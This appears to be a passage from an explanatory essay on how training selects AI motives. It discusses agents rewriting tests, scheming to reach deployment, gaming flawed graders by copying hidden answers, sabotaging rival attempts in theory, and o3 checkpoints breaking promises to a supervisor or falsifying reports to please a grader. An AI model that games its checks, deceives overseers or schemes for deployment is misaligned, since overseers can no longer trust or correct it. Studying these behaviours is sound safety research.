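For example, suppose 1 percent of the shop agent's attempts try to rewrite the tests. Nine in ten of these crash the program and the rest pass, while 60 percent of honest attempts pass. Training only on the attempts that pass cuts the odds of gaming to a sixth of what they were. If the agent gets no better at rewriting tests, it will try to do so in only 0.17 percent of its attempts after one round of training. Training is therefore moving the agent away from rewriting tests, even though a policy that always rewrote them expertly would pass every time.

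Another reply is that dogs may learn in much the same way as models. The biscuit goes to the dog's stomach, while a signal from its tongue and nose triggers chemical changes in its brain that make sitting more likely next time. A trained dog may also keep sitting long after the biscuits stop, which looks like a habit.

If so, the difference between selection and incentive is not simply a difference between machines and animals. A dog, unlike a sampled run, remembers earlier biscuits and so can come to expect another. But a model might learn to expect high scores in some other way, such as from what it has read, and we can't tell from Ringer's description of the training procedure whether it has.

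### Why several motives can earn the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which motivations training is likely to favour. They treat an AI's decisions as produced by "cognitive patterns", computations inside the model that affect its actions. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about some result. They use "motivation" to summarise how the model's outputs depend on its inputs, and do not claim that the network contains a part that corresponds to a wish.

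Their model represents an action's consequences as a chain. For example, a coding agent earns a high reward by passing tests and scoring well with a reward model. Because of that reward, training strengthens the pattern behind the action, which gives the pattern more influence once customers use the agent. That influence has effects in the world. Motivations aimed at different points in this chain can each produce high-scoring behaviour.

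Suppose one of the shop's 40 tests expects the wrong fee. An agent motivated only to get the fees right passes 39 tests, but agents with other motivations can pass all 40.

| Motivation | Why the agent passes the faulty test | Likely behaviour when customers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | It aims for a high score or something closely tied to being selected | Probably continues to do what would score well |
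| Scheming | A high score helps it reach deployment, which it needs for a later goal | Seeks power that helps with that goal |
| A patchwork of narrow motives | It has learned to match any expected output it can see | Depends on the particular motives |

The three agents may submit identical programs during training, so we cannot tell from their scores which motivation produced the programs. A patchwork can consist entirely of habits and reactions to cues. The other two agents seek the score, one for its own sake and the other, the schemer, as a means to something else. Carl resembles the schemer because he cares about the forty tests only for the 1,000 dollars.

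Which motivation emerges also depends on influences other than selection on behaviour, which Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. One general aim may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones, but a narrow rule needs less reasoning to apply. Many possible long-term goals would make an agent seek deployment, which favours scheming. However, a schemer that only earns high scores throughout training may lose its unused reasoning about why it wanted them, and end up seeking the score itself.

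Variety in training also matters, because a patchwork of motives may include none that suits a new kind of task. An agent that can work out what the grader rewards will do better on such tasks, and training will strengthen that tendency. But if developers use only a handful of graders, an agent with one narrow motive for each might earn almost as much reward.

Mallen and Shlegeris do not expect training to find the highest-scoring behaviour. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying some of the exploits that would have raised their scores, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. Training could therefore preserve an agent whose goal is correct fees, even if it passes only 39 tests.

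The order of events may also matter. If early training punishes a clumsy exploit a few times, the policy may never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this somewhat plausible and say that their model would then be little help in predicting motives. Developers also test policies before release and change the training if they dislike the results. This second kind of selection may favour different motives from the first.

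### Seeking success in different senses

*Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026) extends the idea to agents that seek success in different senses. One agent might seek the highest score for the whole run, and another might seek credit only for its current action. When training gives a single score at the end, as is usual for language models, the two behave identically, so their scores don't favour either. A third agent might seek influence in deployment, even if that lowers its current score.

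Developers could try to tell some of these agents apart with what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. The model can work out that accepting may prevent its release. In theory, an agent that cares only about its current score would accept, while one that wants influence in deployment would refuse, as an honest agent might.

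The test fails if the model does not believe the offer. It can also become less useful if developers train the model until it stops accepting, because the resulting model may distrust such offers or protect its chance of release, and either would be harder to detect. To want influence in deployment, a model needs some idea of how its current attempts shape the later model. Research from April 2026 indicates that some models can reason about how their attempts will affect later training.

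Redwood also mentions that an agent might come to care about beating its rivals, a motive especially close to a contestant's. This could arise because some training methods give an attempt credit for how far it beats other attempts at the same task. If it scores 60 and the others average 50, it gets credit for 10 points. If it could sabotage the others so that they averaged 30, it would get credit for 30, and training would favour the sabotage. This is only a theoretical possibility, and attempts in separate folders normally cannot sabotage each other.

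### Changing the grader while the weights stay fixed

To find out whether an agent has a habit, follows cues or seeks the score, the company has to keep the agent's weights fixed and change the grader in a way the agent can notice. The shop could do this in three steps, running the agent many times at each step.

1. Remove the test file and every mention of testing. If the agent still stores answers, it probably has a habit.
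2. Restore the tests and add a note that secret tests will decide the winner. An agent that reacts only to test files still stores the fees, while a score-seeking agent writes a calculation.
3. Introduce a rule that training never covered and that conflicts with the user's request. For example, the user asks for detailed comments, while a file describing the grader offers points for leaving them out.

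The last step is needed because an honest agent might also write a calculation after reading about the secret tests. If the attempts follow the grader against the user's request, a wish to help the user no longer explains the change. Reversing the rule again would show whether the behaviour changes back.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) carried out part of such a test in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* to identify gamed answers. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. After training, a version of the small model Qwen2.5-3B had learned to copy this number, so it failed when they removed the number or replaced it with a wrong one.

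The model's answers changed with the prompt, so it was at least following a cue. It may also have been seeking a high score. An agent seeking one would also copy the number if the right answer had always been in that place and nothing in the prompt indicated that copying no longer worked. In a further test, the prompt could state that the problem numbers were now random. If the model understood this and still copied them, it would probably be following a cue rather than seeking the score.

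In another version, the flawed grader accepted the correct answer or any negative number, and some models learned to add a minus sign. Wang, Joshi and colleagues then rescored the same answers with a sound grader. The rescoring shows which answers depended on the flaw, but not how the models would respond to the sound grader, because they never encountered it.

### Reversing a model's beliefs about the grader

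Test awareness is a problem here too, because a model that reads about a new grader in its prompt may side with the user if it expects the real grader to reward that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed models' beliefs about the grader through training rather than through the prompt.

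Two copies of the same model were each trained on roughly 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents stated that OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. Single and double quotation marks work the same way in Python, so neither is a better solution.

The documents described preferences and did not show models acting on them. Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

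R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double),

where R is the share of programs that mainly use double quotation marks. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader over users. The conflict between the two is important because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users had the same preference.

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, using three coding styles and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly. The differences changed comparatively little when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another, so a growing willingness to follow any authority does not fully explain the trend.

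Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing its task by requiring it to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed. The documents now described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, in which one rewarded task completion and the other rewarded honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty |
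|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Reversing the belief changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

A fixed habit cannot explain these differences, since both copies came from the same checkpoint and worked on the same task. A narrow reaction to cues is also a poor explanation, because the prompt did not reveal which preferences the model had learned. The late checkpoint seems to have had a more general tendency to do what it believed graders reward. This resembles how a contestant responds to a new rule, although the finding concerns checkpoints without safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released.

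Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to game coding tests. On one coding style, the average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the gaming version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned. Training on a flawed grader can therefore produce more than a habit of using one exploit, though the effect was much larger for gpt-oss-120b than for Kimi K2.5.

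To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, each to please a known party. The method mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that model's weak training.

The experiment also departs from the ideal test because training on the documents changes the weights, and Højmark and colleagues have to assume that it changed only the intended beliefs. Their evidence of a rising trend comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks. They also had to adjust the method extensively before it worked reliably, so a null result on another model could mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs. The method also cannot distinguish a model that pursues a high score for its own sake from one that pursues it for some further purpose.

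### Firms that look like maximisers

Economists faced a similar problem in explaining why firms behave as if they maximised profit, when managers often cannot know which price or product would earn the most. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that the market can make firms look like maximisers because profitable firms survive and the others close, whatever their reasons for acting. An economist can therefore predict what kinds of firm will remain without assuming that any of them chose well.

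Alchian imagined travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol supplies move to another road, some of the travellers stranded on that road can set off again. The traffic pattern changes although nobody has changed route. Similarly, the shop got a better program when it rescored its finished repairs on forty-five tests, although no run had changed.

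In Alchian's account, a firm must make a profit to survive, but it doesn't need to make the largest possible profit. It only has to do well enough against its actual rivals. Similarly, the winner of ten runs only has to beat the other nine. This is another reason not to assume that a successful policy has found the highest-scoring behaviour, or that it was looking for it.

Alchian also discussed firms that imitate successful rivals, which is closer to training on winning attempts than to best-of-n sampling. A manager who doesn't know why a rival succeeds may copy its lucky or irrelevant practices along with the useful ones. A model that imitates a winning repair can likewise learn the stored fees along with the sound code around them.

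The comparison is most helpful when selection continues. If a new tax makes one way of doing business unprofitable, firms that depend on it close, and the industry changes even if no manager changes how they work. Similarly, if the company changes its tests and keeps selecting or retraining, it should get repairs that do better on the new tests, as long as some attempts do well on them. A model of contestants who try to maximise their scores may then predict the direction of the change, whatever the agent's motives.

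That prediction can fail when selection stops. A firm that found the right price by luck may keep charging it after its customers change, possibly until it runs out of money. A frozen agent with a habit of storing fees will also keep storing them under the new tests, with no equivalent of bankruptcy to stop it.
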